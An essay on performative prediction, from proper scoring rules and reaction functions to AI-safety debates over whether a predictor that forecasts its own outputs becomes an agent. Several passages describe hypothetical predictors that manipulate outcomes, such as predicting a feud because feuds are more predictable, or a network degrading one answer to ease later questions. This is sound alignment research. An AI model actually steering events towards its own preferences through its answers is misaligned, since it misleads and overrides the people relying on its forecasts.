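# Does a predictor that forecasts its own outputs become a decision-maker?

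## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor is a system that people build or train to report how likely events are, with no other stated objective. Examples include weather models and the programs banks use to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. A weather model's forecast doesn't affect whether a storm comes, but some forecasts do affect the events they predict, because people read them and act on them. In the extreme case, the event is the predictor's own output. There may then be several forecasts that would each come true if the predictor announced it.

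Whatever determines which of those answers the system gives looks somewhat like a decision, even though nobody asked the system to decide anything. *Predictors as Agents*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a website for research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions), attributes a predictor's "capacity for agency" to there being more than one such answer. The ideas needed to judge that claim come mostly from statistics and from an old debate about whether economists can forecast in public at all.

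### Forecasts and scores

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event. For an event that either happens or does not, the forecast is a single probability p between 0 and 1. Such a forecast is hard to grade because a forecaster who announces a 70 per cent chance of rain may have been right even if the day stays dry.

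A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome, and a grader can average these numbers over many occasions. The best-known example, the quadratic or Brier score, dates from 1950. It is a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7. The expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9, and 0.30 for claiming certainty. In general, for a belief q and a report p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when the forecaster honestly reports q.

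Some sensible-looking rules reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest report and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. A scoring rule is *proper* when no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* when every dishonest report has a worse one. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that it is also, up to a sign, the loss on which developers train large language models.

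This arithmetic assumes that q stays fixed as p varies. For example, the chance of rain is 0.7 whether the forecaster reports 0.7 or 0.9. If the report can change the chance, honesty is no longer guaranteed.

### The reaction function

Let the *reaction function* f(p) be the true probability of the event once the forecast p is public. For rain, f is a flat line because the forecast doesn't affect the chance of rain. A forecast p is *self-consistent* when f(p) = p, which means that it is still correct once public. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f. Replacing q with f(p) in the expected Brier penalty makes both parts of the penalty depend on the forecast, so one self-consistent forecast can have a lower expected penalty than another.

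Forecasts tend to fulfil themselves where f rises, because a higher forecast makes the event more likely, and to defeat themselves where f falls. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of machine-learning research on such feedback, gives an everyday example of each. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it, which makes the road busier.

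Self-defeating forecasts look at first as if they could never be right. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains a formula for an election in which a forecast of near-certain victory keeps the favourite's supporters at home. Say the favourite would win with probability 0.9 if nobody published a forecast. The formula then becomes f(p) = 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w), with w = 4(p − 0.5)², so that a more extreme forecast pulls the race harder towards an even contest. Publishing 0.9 lowers the chance to 0.64. Publishing 0.64 instead brings most of the supporters out again, and the chance is 0.87. A forecaster who goes on correcting in this way gets 0.68, then 0.85, then 0.71, wrong every time but by less and less, and the numbers close in on 0.78. That forecast is self-consistent. It is also the only one, as it must be whenever f falls throughout, because a falling curve can meet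 the rising diagonal f(p) = p only once. (This f does rise for forecasts below one half, but it stays well above the diagonal there.)

### A startup with three correct forecasts

Rising reaction functions allow more than one. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks a question-answering system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer as well. How hard everyone then works, and how much money arrives, depends on the number. Heitzig gives the example an explicit reaction function:

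f(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(αp + β), with α = −25/12 and β = −25/36.

The long product is the difference between the probability the system announces and the startup's resulting chance of success. Between 0 and 1, it is zero only at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so those three answers are self-consistent and equally accurate. If the system announces 0.1, the investors hold back and the startup has a 10 per cent chance, while announcing 0.8 or 0.9 gives it an 80 or 90 per cent chance.

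The three answers differ in what happens if the system starts near one of them and repeatedly corrects its forecast. In each correction, it works out the probability that results from announcing its current number, then announces that probability instead. The table shows these corrections for Heitzig's function from four starting points.

| First announcement | After one correction | After two | After three | Ends up at |
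|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.417 | 0.325 | 0.241 | 0.1 |
| 0.79 | 0.788 | 0.786 | 0.784 | 0.1 |
| 0.81 | 0.812 | 0.813 | 0.815 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.917 | 0.9 |

Forecasts near 0.1 return to 0.1 and forecasts near 0.9 return to 0.9, so these two answers are *stable*. The answer 0.8 is *unstable*, because forecasts slightly below it move down to 0.1 and forecasts slightly above it move up to 0.9. This happens because each correction multiplies a small error by roughly the slope of f at the self-consistent answer. Heitzig computes slopes of about 0.49 at 0.1 and 0.79 at 0.9, so each correction shrinks errors by about a half near 0.1 and about a fifth near 0.9. At 0.8 the slope is 1.17, so errors grow by about a sixth.

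The forecast 0.8 is correct even though it is unstable, and a system that solved f(p) = p directly could announce it. Stability matters for systems that reach their answers by trial and adjustment. Whether a given predictor does so depends on how it works and how its builders trained it.

The founder asked how likely success is, and that question has three correct answers, which lead to very different companies. Heitzig thinks a system that picks one of them makes a decision about the founder's world "on grounds the question never supplied". He proposes that the system report a set of values instead.

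### From a bank run to a theorem

The phenomenon is much older than machine learning. The sociologist Robert Merton gave it its usual name in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He describes an imaginary Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues frighten more depositors, and within two days the bank really is insolvent. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not change when astronomers predict its return. A footnote mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which alters behaviour so that it fails to come true.

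Merton's definition says the prophecy begins as a *false* belief, as it did with the bank, which was sound. This fits the startup badly, because there is no earlier fact about the founder's prospects, independent of what is announced, that would make 0.9 wrong and 0.1 right. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, meets the same difficulty with other examples and widens the definition to beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening. The depositors, for example, think they are reacting to the bank's insolvency when they are causing it. British drivers, by contrast, keep to the left because they expect others to do so, and they know that this is the reason. A predictor that knew its own reaction function would be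 more like the drivers than the depositors.

Oesterheld and colleagues model the bank run with a reaction function. A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast p of the probability of a run, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the resulting probability of a run is f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The slopes of f at these points are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so the middle forecast is again the unstable one, because its slope is greater than 1. The newspaper could publish a reassuring forecast of 0.1 or an alarming one of 0.9, and either would be accurate.

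Economists worried about the opposite problem, that there might be no correct public forecast. In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that an economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. If the forecaster allows for the reaction, the public reacts to the corrected forecast, and so on without end. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, answered this problem in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which nobody hears, from a public one. In Heitzig's startup example, the chance of success is 0.4 if the system declines to answer, so 0.4 is correct as a private prediction, but publishing it would lower the chance to about 0.31.

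The 1954 papers showed that a correct public prediction exists whenever the reaction function is continuous and its values stay within bounds. Their proofs used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but for a single probability a simple graph is enough, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain. The graph is a square with the forecast p along the bottom and the resulting probability f(p) up the side, and the two are equal on the rising diagonal. The curve f starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because f is continuous, it must meet the diagonal at some point, where f(p) = p.

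This argument requires f to be continuous. If an event were certain to happen after any forecast below one half and certain not to happen after any other forecast, the curve would jump over the diagonal and no forecast would be correct. Even when a correct forecast exists, a forecaster has to know f to find it, including how far the public believes forecasts. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that real forecasters may never know f. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a richer model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

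Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, has since removed much of the difficulty by letting the forecaster randomise and learn from experience. The forecaster does not need to know f in advance, and f does not have to be continuous. In the case with the jump, a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51 will match the outcomes on average. But Perdomo warns that forecasts can agree with outcomes in this sense and still explain none of the variation in them.

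The theorem shows that a correct public forecast exists, but not that repeated correction will reach it. For example, if f(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who starts at 0.3 and keeps adjusting alternates forever between 0.3 and 0.7, even though 0.5 is a correct public forecast. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) corrects a philosopher who had read the theorem as saying that the forecaster's successive adjustments eventually catch up with the public.

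Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, it may not be the only one. The pencil has to touch the diagonal at least once, but it can cross more than once, as it does for the startup and the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues give the standard assumption that guarantees exactly one self-consistent forecast, which is that any change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. This holds when the public's reaction dampens changes in the forecast. Investors and depositors who watch one another can amplify those changes, at least over part of the range, and there the assumption fails. Having several correct forecasts was not much of a problem for the economists of 1954, because they had set out to show that there was at least one.

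### When the event is the answer itself

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* gives a second formula, for forecasts that move the chance of an event closer to the forecast, as forecasts of inflation may do. Let q be the chance of the event if the forecast had no effect. After a forecast p, the chance becomes f(p) = αp + (1 − α)q, where α, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the forecast's effect. At α = 0 the forecast has no effect. For any α below 1, the only self-consistent forecast is q, but other forecasts come closer to being self-consistent as α grows. For example, if q = 0.3 and the forecast is 0.8, the true chance is 0.55 when α = 0.5, so the forecast is far off. When α = 0.99, the true chance is 0.795, and very few records of outcomes would reveal the error.

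At α = 1 the formula becomes f(p) = p, which no longer depends on q, so every number from 0 to 1 is self-consistent. This is the limiting case of an *own-output forecast*, a forecast of an event that is, or depends entirely on, the predictor's own answer. Suppose an engineer wires a lamp to light with exactly the probability a predictor announces, then asks the predictor how likely the lamp is to light. Any answer is correct, whether 0.2 or 0.95. Repeated correction changes nothing, because there is never an error to correct. The distinction between stable and unstable answers also no longer applies, because if the predictor's answer moves from 0.2 to 0.3, then 0.3 is correct. If the engineer instead wired the lamp to light only when the announced number is above one half, there would be two self-consistent answers, 0 and 1. Even with perfect knowledge of the wiring, the predictor would have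 no fact about the lamp from which to work out which one to give.

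## The argument from self-forecasting to choice

The lamp is an artificial case, but some writers on AI safety think that a powerful enough predictor would face the same situation in ordinary use. In 2019, *Predictors as Agents* presented this idea as a claim about machine learning, and Abram Demski, who studies the theory of reasoning and decision-making, put it into a story.

### The laboratory and the Predict-O-Matic

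*Predictors as Agents* imagines a model that watches an AI laboratory through a video camera and predicts what the camera will show. Its developers train it to make its predictions match what the camera later records, with less weight on the distant future. Before the laboratory's researchers hire someone or start a project, they ask the model how things will turn out and act on its answer, so what the camera records depends partly on what the model predicted. The essay argues that a powerful enough model would learn this as it learns any other regularity, and would come to account for its own predictions when predicting what happens in the laboratory. To be accurate, it would then have to give a prediction that stays true after the researchers have acted on it.

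Suppose two of those researchers, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting, and Bob asks the system what Alice will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him in public, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him on an important issue, he decides he was wrong and makes peace, and she supports him. Either prediction comes true. According to the essay, the system will give the prediction that leads to more predictable events, because it scores better on those. If feuds are more regular than friendships, it will predict the denunciation and so start a feud. The author later withdrew this claim about what training favours, but it is only one possible account of how the system settles on an answer.

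Demski's story, published in October 2019, leaves open whether a predictor that forecasts its own outputs becomes a decision-maker. The Predict-O-Matic answers questions about the future, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to better match what people have observed. An intern points out that several predictions may be valid, because each would come true if the machine made it, and that the machine must choose among them somehow. A mathematician contrasts the machine with systems that learn to collect rewards, and hints that its training might never arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction. An engineer suspects that it might even act to increase prediction error. An economist compares it to a market in which people bet on decisions, then decides that a market for bets on events is a better comparison.

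In a commentary published two days later, Demski says that he doesn't confidently stand behind any character's view of what would happen, and that he meant the ending partly to suggest that nobody had got it right. So it would be a mistake to attribute the intern's argument to him. He also raises one of the main objections to it.

### The argument in seven premises

Put together, the two versions come to something like this:

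1. The predictor's answer affects the event that the answer is about.
2. The predictor represents this effect, so its picture of the world includes its own answer and what follows from it.
3. An accurate predictor gives a self-consistent answer.
4. There are several self-consistent answers.
5. The evidence does not favour one of them over the others.
6. Something in the system or its training therefore determines which one it gives.
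7. Whatever determines this is making a choice, and a choice expresses a goal.

The startup example satisfies premises 1 and 4, and premise 5 seems to follow. Evidence about the founder and her investors can establish the reaction function, and so the list of self-consistent answers, but not which of those answers is true, because that depends on an answer the predictor has not yet given. The predictor may also have evidence about its own habits, such as that it usually gives the most optimistic answer available, but then the habit breaks the tie, as premise 6 asserts.

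One way to escape the argument is to ask the predictor how likely an event would be if its answer had no effect on the world, as some researchers have proposed. Heitzig objects that whoever reads the answer is no longer in that situation, so the answer describes the wrong world. In the founder's case, the answer would be the private prediction of 0.4, which stops being correct once she and her investors hear it.

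Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest asking for conditional forecasts. In their example, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 infections is above one half, and distancing prevents them. If the forecast is one half or lower, the government does nothing and infections rise. No single probability is correct, but a forecaster can truthfully say that there will certainly be many infections without distancing and few with it. Publishing both forecasts doesn't make either false, because a forecast affects infections only through the government's decision.

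When the conditions in the question block every path from forecast to outcome in this way, there is exactly one correct answer, and premise 4 fails. The government then has to decide whether to impose distancing. Blocking every path would be harder in the founder's case, because the question would have to specify everything her investors and staff might do after reading the forecast.

### Three conclusions

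People draw at least three conclusions from these premises, and each needs different support. The outcome claim is that the system's answer settles the outcome. The ranking claim is that the system selects its answer by a systematic ranking. The goal claim, the most ambitious, is that the system is an agent with goals.

The outcome claim needs premise 1, in a form strong enough that different answers lead to different outcomes. Premises 3 to 5 add that accuracy and evidence don't determine which answer is given. The claim doesn't need premises 2 and 7. If the founder's question-answering system broke down, a technician could write 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 on slips of paper, draw one at random, and send it to the investors as the official forecast. The draw would determine the company's future even though a random draw has no goals.

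The ranking claim needs a much stronger version of premise 6 than the one listed. The listed version is nearly trivial, because something determines the output of any machine, even if it is only a rounding error or a random number. A ranking is a pattern that holds over many questions, such as always giving the self-consistent answer closest to certainty. If the system itself does the ranking by comparing what would happen after each possible answer, the claim also needs premise 2. *Predictors as Agents* made a ranking claim of this kind, based on predictability.

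The goal claim depends on premise 7, and I think even a perfectly systematic rule falls short of it.<br>

A program could try 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and announce the first self-consistent answer. Asked about the startup, it announces 0.1, and the company probably fails. Asked about the bank run from the earlier example, it also announces 0.1, and the bank probably survives. Both times it picks the smallest self-consistent number, regardless of what happens to the company or the bank. To show that a system has a goal, one would have to show that its selections depend on the outcomes themselves, and would still do so if the options changed.

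Heitzig's version of the argument stays close to the outcome claim. He writes that "choosing among them is an act", but he worries mainly about what that act could become. Any rule for picking an answer leaves the system some discretion, and a capable system could learn to use that discretion to get outcomes it prefers. He suggests that a preference for more predictable worlds could emerge this way.

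Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, accept much of the argument but reject its conclusion about goals. They propose a predictor that forecasts the effects of its own published answers, as premises 1 and 2 require, but they call these forecasts "predictions about the world, not choices made to bring about a preferred outcome". Their reason is that the predictor is trained using only a fixed set of data and a prior (the probabilities the system starts from). What happens after it gives an answer never feeds back into training, so training does not directly favor a preference about those later events.

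This is a serious reply to the goal claim, and to any ranking claim based on rewards for good outcomes, but it doesn't address the outcome claim. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely to arise by accident. But a predictor that tells the founder 0.1 isn't understating anything, since 0.1 is correct once announced. According to Heitzig, the research programme of Bengio and colleagues currently leaves the selection to audited human judgement.

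### Do predictors reach self-consistent answers?

Premise 3 is true by definition if "accurate" means correct after the announcement, because an accurate answer is then a self-consistent one. But the argument also depends on the claim that the predictors people actually build will be accurate in this sense. In his commentary, Demski denies that most learning algorithms choose a self-consistent answer. Typically, nothing guarantees that they reach one, and they may cycle through answers or wander among them indefinitely.

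Ordinary training corrects a system after the fact, by comparing its answer with what happened and moving the system towards the answer it should have given. Demski's essay *Partial Agency* describes this as optimisation in one direction, in which training changes beliefs to fit the world but does not specifically reward changing the world to fit beliefs.

Demski imagines a neural network that could answer one question slightly worse in a way that made a later question much easier. The parts of the network responsible for this manipulation would bear the loss on the first question, but the gain on the second would go to every part that helped answer it, including parts that had done nothing to make it easier. Over time, the parts that only helped answer could displace the parts that manipulated. Demski thinks the network could still learn to manipulate if the same parts happened to do both,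 but that this arrangement would be fragile.

Demski compares the resulting behaviour to fashion, where publicity entrenches some trends and ends others. An invented example shows how a forecaster can get stuck in a cycle. Suppose followers wear ties as often as they expect trend-setters to, while trend-setters avoid whatever they expect followers to wear. A magazine forecasts that 90 per cent of trend-setters and 60 per cent of followers will wear ties. In response, only 40 per cent of trend-setters wear ties, while 90 per cent of followers do. If the magazine always publishes the latest figures as its next forecast, the following results are 10 and 40 per cent, then 60 and 10, then 90 and 60 again. The only self-consistent forecast is 50 per cent for both groups, and the magazine never reaches it. It would converge on that forecast if it moved only halfway towards the latest figures each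 time. Although the magazine is always wrong, its forecasts change how both groups dress each season. The outcome claim can therefore hold without premise 3, but the magazine has not selected among correct answers.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard the general problem is. It studies developers who fit a model to data, deploy it, and refit it to the data that the deployment has changed. A number ρ measures the strength of the feedback. For a single forecast graded by squared error, ρ is the steepest slope of the reaction function, upwards or downwards. Earlier work had shown that repeated refitting converges when ρ is below 1 and can fail to converge when ρ equals 1.

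Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when ρ can exceed 1, finding a model that remains the best fit after its own deployment is PPAD-complete, even approximately. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player can gain by changing only their own. Computer scientists don't expect an efficient general method for either problem. The result applies to worst cases with many interacting quantities. For a single number, such as the founder's chance of success, a computer can scan the range from 0 to 1.

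Premises 3 and 4 are in tension, though both can hold. If 0.1 and 0.9 are both self-consistent, moving the forecast from one to the other moves the true probability by the same amount, so the slope must reach at least 1 somewhere between them. The standard guarantee that refitting will find a self-consistent answer requires the slope to stay below 1, so it does not apply when there are several such answers. Refitting can still find one without that guarantee. In the startup example, the reaction function rises throughout, so repeated corrections move steadily in one direction and converge on a self-consistent answer. But anyone who relies on the argument has to show that refitting converges in the case at hand.

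The randomising forecaster that Perdomo describes supports a weaker form of premise 3. Its error is the average gap between forecasts and outcomes, measured by a set of tests chosen in advance, and it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. Because the error is an average, individual forecasts need not be self-consistent.

### An algorithm that does search

Demski names logical induction as an exception to his objection. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. Each day, it looks for prices at which a combined trader, representing many betting strategies, could gain almost nothing however the statements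 turned out. The trader's bets depend on the prices, so the algorithm, like a public forecaster, has to allow for a reaction to its own answer. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, because the bets vary continuously with the prices. The algorithm finds them by going through a list of all possible sets of prices until one works.

Garrabrant and colleagues test this on a sentence stating that its own price on a given day will be below 80 cents. Any price below 80 cents makes the sentence true, and any other price makes it false, so no price is exactly right. For a series of such sentences, the algorithm's prices get so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on. If the sentence instead states that its price will be above 80 cents, a price of zero and a price of one dollar would both leave the traders nothing to win, and the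 order of the list could determine which one the algorithm gives.

List order is hardly a goal, but Demski points out that an algorithm that explicitly searches for self-consistent answers can also select the best one by some criterion. If a programmer replaced list order with a preference for prices that lead to successful startups, the search would look much more like decision-making. However, the search takes a lot of computation, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

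A predictor may also drift into a self-consistent answer without searching for one. Demski describes someone who often asks the machine what they are going to do, and who tends to do what it predicts. The forecasts make the person's behaviour a little more regular, and the machine learns the new pattern, especially where its forecasts work well as suggestions. Its next forecasts make the behaviour more regular still, until the person and the machine settle on a self-fulfilling forecast. If the machine can foresee some of this process, it may forecast the eventual habit straight away, so that more of the convergence happens in the machine's own computation. That depends on premise 2, because the machine would have to represent the influence of its own forecasts.

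## Whether a predictor models itself

Premise 2 is that the predictor's model of the world includes its own answer and that answer's consequences. Most forecasting programs don't represent their own answers. A weather model, for example, represents air pressure and humidity but not tomorrow's published forecast. Shortly after Demski's story appeared, John Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that a far more capable predictor might also lack a representation of its own answers. He offered $100 to the first commenter who could explain crisply how such a machine might still go wrong.

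### The dualist objection

Maxwell calls today's learning algorithms "Cartesian dualists", after Descartes's division between the mind and the physical world. An algorithm that receives data about itself looks for patterns in them as in any other data. The Predict-O-Matic may learn that the world contains a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, whose forecasts tend to come true, but nothing marks that machine as the one doing the calculation. Maxwell suspects that a builder would have to write special code to add this marker, which he calls an "ego".

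The engineer in Demski's story remarks that the probability of an observation, given a prediction of it, collapses into the probability of an event given itself, which is 1. Maxwell replies that this could happen only if the predictor already had its answer while still working it out, which would take time travel. A predictive model computes its output from inputs that don't include that output. A human stock analyst can draft a column, notice that publishing it would make investors sell, and look for a column that would still be right after publication. A plain predictor lacks that extra step. If it had learned only from startups whose founders never saw a forecast, it would give the founder from the earlier example her private prediction of 0.4, without checking whether announcing this number makes it wrong, which it does.

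Demski replied in the comments on Maxwell's post that a predictor can have a good estimate of its answer before giving it. For example, a system that has advised a thousand founders can use its past answers to estimate roughly what it will tell the next one. The estimate can be useful even if the answers drift predictably. According to Demski, the estimate becomes less detailed if the system starts to anticipate its own anticipation, because the answers then change too fast to learn. So a predictor can still make an informed guess about its coming answer, though the timing argument rules out certainty.

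### A predictor that simulates itself

Maxwell imagines that the Predict-O-Matic models most of the world coarsely and adds detail where it would improve the forecast. When the founder asks about her startup, the forecast depends heavily on what the machine is about to tell her. To work that out precisely, the machine has to simulate itself. The simulated machine then has to do the same, and so on without end. Maxwell calls this a "hall of mirrors". A naive program would never produce an answer, which he considers useless but not necessarily dangerous.

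A program that does answer must cut the regress short somehow. Maxwell suggests a monitoring process that detects when a model is using a lot of computation to no effect and replaces it with a coarser one. Or the machine may lack the data for a detailed self-model and use a rule of thumb about its own record instead. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), he describes how a machine that underestimates its own computing power could simulate a weaker copy of itself, which would simulate a still weaker one, and so on until a copy near the bottom of the stack crashes.

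Suppose the lowest copy in such a stack crashes and gives no forecast. Under the startup's reaction function, the copy above it answers 0.4, and the copies above that, each predicting what would follow from the answer below, give 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.12. A tall enough stack ends up at the self-consistent answer, 0.1. This is repeated correction again, except that it happens inside the machine before anyone hears a forecast.

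If the assumption at the bottom of the stack is a rule of thumb that the machine usually answers 0.85, rather than a crash, the successive answers rise instead, through 0.855 and 0.859, towards 0.9. This crude assumption determines which company the founder gets, though nobody may have chosen it with startups in mind.

Rubi and Johannes (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, consider building in such an assumption deliberately. The predictor would forecast a world in which a prior over its outputs, or a simpler forecasting system, stands in for its own answers. This stops the regress immediately and gives exactly one answer, but that answer may be wrong once announced. If the stand-in always gave 0.5, the predictor would tell the founder 0.417, and the founder's actual chance would then be 0.325. Rubi and Johannes acknowledge that their idea doesn't determine which stand-in to use.

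In theory, a predictor can represent itself without an endless regress. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers programs that predict one another by running one another's code, and so loop forever. It replaces the simulation with a hypothetical oracle that answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may itself use the oracle. If a program uses the oracle to check whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite, either definite answer would be false. The oracle therefore answers yes or no at random with equal probability, and the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle is consistent in this way about every program that is sure to finish.

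More than one such oracle may exist. If a program asks the same question and then outputs whatever the oracle answers, the oracle can consistently answer yes every time, answer no every time, or toss a fair coin. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. They prove that a predictor with access to its own forecasts exists, but note that it may not be unique. They add that a reflective oracle fills in arbitrary answers for programs that never finish. A program that only simulates itself never finishes, so the oracle could give it any probability from 0 to 1, as with the lamp.

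Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies an ideal predictor that uses one fixed oracle. Other hypotheses can be built from that predictor's own forecasts, but none can outscore it by more than a fixed amount that depends on the length of the hypothesis's description. Fixing the oracle settles any ties in advance. No real computer could run these predictors exactly, but their existence means that the regress of a predictor modeling itself is a practical obstacle, not a contradiction.

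### One mechanism or two

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Maxwell's post that training could produce an ego without anyone writing code for it, because machine learning tends to favour simple models. If the training data contain so much about the predictor that it has to form some model of itself, a network with a separate self-model would hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its description of that machinery. A network that used one mechanism for both would be simpler.

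Maxwell objected that a learner compresses its data, which usually doesn't include the learner's own machinery. A file-compression program has no special advantage when it compresses its own source code. Hubinger replied that training simplifies the model, not the data. In a network such as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, developers fix only the general architecture. Training supplies everything about how the network predicts, so the pressure towards simplicity applies to all of that.

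Maxwell then proposed testing a network by hiding some of its parameters and having it predict them from the others. He said it would do terribly, because it has no awareness of what it is looking at. Hubinger called this the wrong task, since a network can represent how it predicts, and therefore what it will output, without representing its parameters. (Researchers have since tested how well language models predict their own outputs.) Maxwell allowed that a predictor might find itself unusually easy to model, but he thought it could still treat itself as one more object, just as someone can assume that two staplers work alike without thinking they are the same stapler. Hubinger did not take this to mean that they agreed.

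Hubinger's argument assumes a predictor that already needs a self-model, so it doesn't show that training will create that need. It does give a reason to expect that such a self-model would be accurate. But if the predictor reuses its own machinery to work out what it will announce next, that calculation has to answer the same question again. This creates a regress, which the system still needs some way to end.

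### Past data and live outcomes

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Maxwell's post, thought the answer depends on how developers train the system. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which corrects past errors in many small steps. Finnveden argued that this process keeps whatever predicts well, whether or not the resulting model is dualist. In *online* training, the system makes real forecasts, and developers grade them once the outcomes are known. A model that happens to allow for its own influence, and so finds self-consistent answers, will do better than one that doesn't. In *offline* training, the system learns from a fixed collection of past cases. Its forecasts can't change those outcomes, so Finnveden expected the result to be "pretty dualistic".

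He illustrated the point with a cruder algorithm, which randomly changes the system after each forecast by an amount proportional to the error. If the system advises many founders like the one in the example, and its error is measured against their overall success rate, the changes shrink to zero only where the forecast matches that rate, at 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. If it learned instead from an archive of founders who never saw a forecast, it would settle at 0.4. Finnveden added that gradient descent is harder to analyse, because it calculates each adjustment as though the forecast had no effect on the data.

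Maxwell said the online version sounded like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does, and that he had a different design in mind. Finnveden replied that developers could switch from one to the other without noticing. They might let the system forecast the future, correct it once the outcomes are known, and assume this is no different from training on old records. The two agreed on the main point. Finnveden accepted that fixed past data would produce a dualist predictor. Asked whether rewarding live forecasts that come true would lead a system to self-consistent answers, Maxwell replied "Fair enough" and said he had been thinking of training on past data.

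The claim about past data is less secure than they thought. As Rubi and Johannes point out, those data contain no case in which the predictor's own answer affected the outcome. A model that would account for its influence and one that would ignore it can therefore make the same forecasts throughout training and get the same scores. Developers would see the difference only once people began acting on the answers. The data may also include other people's published forecasts, from which a system could learn how investors react to forecasts. Offline training removes the pressure on a system to model its own influence, but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

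Bengio and colleagues also train only on fixed data. Their predictor represents its influence by estimating what would happen if someone set its published answer to a given value. For the founder, it estimates f(0.1), f(0.5) or f(0.9), each of which has exactly one correct value. The predictor can model every effect of its answers without estimating which answer it will give. Bengio and colleagues also rule out choosing between saved versions of the predictor by their accuracy after release, because that would let live outcomes back into training. According to *AI Safety* (2026), current frontier models differ from this design because they are rewarded for the downstream effects of their predictions.

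### Reliable forecasters and repeated questions

In his follow-up, Maxwell conceded that even a dualist predictor can arrive at self-fulfilling answers. Suppose its model of the world includes a forecaster whose workings are unknown but whose predictions always seem to come true, and suppose it drafts its own forecasts by revising the parts until they are consistent. The founder is about to consult the forecaster. A draft in which she is given a forecast of 0.5 is inconsistent, because that forecast would put her chance below 0.5. If the predictor lowers the forecast accordingly, her chance falls again, and the revisions continue until the forecast matches her chance. The forecaster could be the predictor itself, seen from outside, or another company's product.

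Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked for a fuller explanation, and Maxwell described two machines, A and B. A has evidence that B is extremely accurate, and someone important is about to act on B's forecast. A might consider a million candidate stories, each containing a different forecast by B, and discard those in which B is wrong, leaving only self-fulfilling forecasts. Maxwell admitted that revising a single story step by step might fail, since fixing one mismatch can create another. He still expected a good search to succeed, because self-consistent stories are among the most plausible.

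Repeated questioning can have the same result with a simpler predictor. Suppose people keep asking the predictor the same question, and each time it receives the latest news, including its own last answer. The founder would hear the same falling series of answers as in the stack of simulations, but over weeks. The predictor doesn't need a model of itself, because it receives its previous answer as published news. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on the original post, gave a simple model in which a learner settles on a self-fulfilling answer without representing its own influence.

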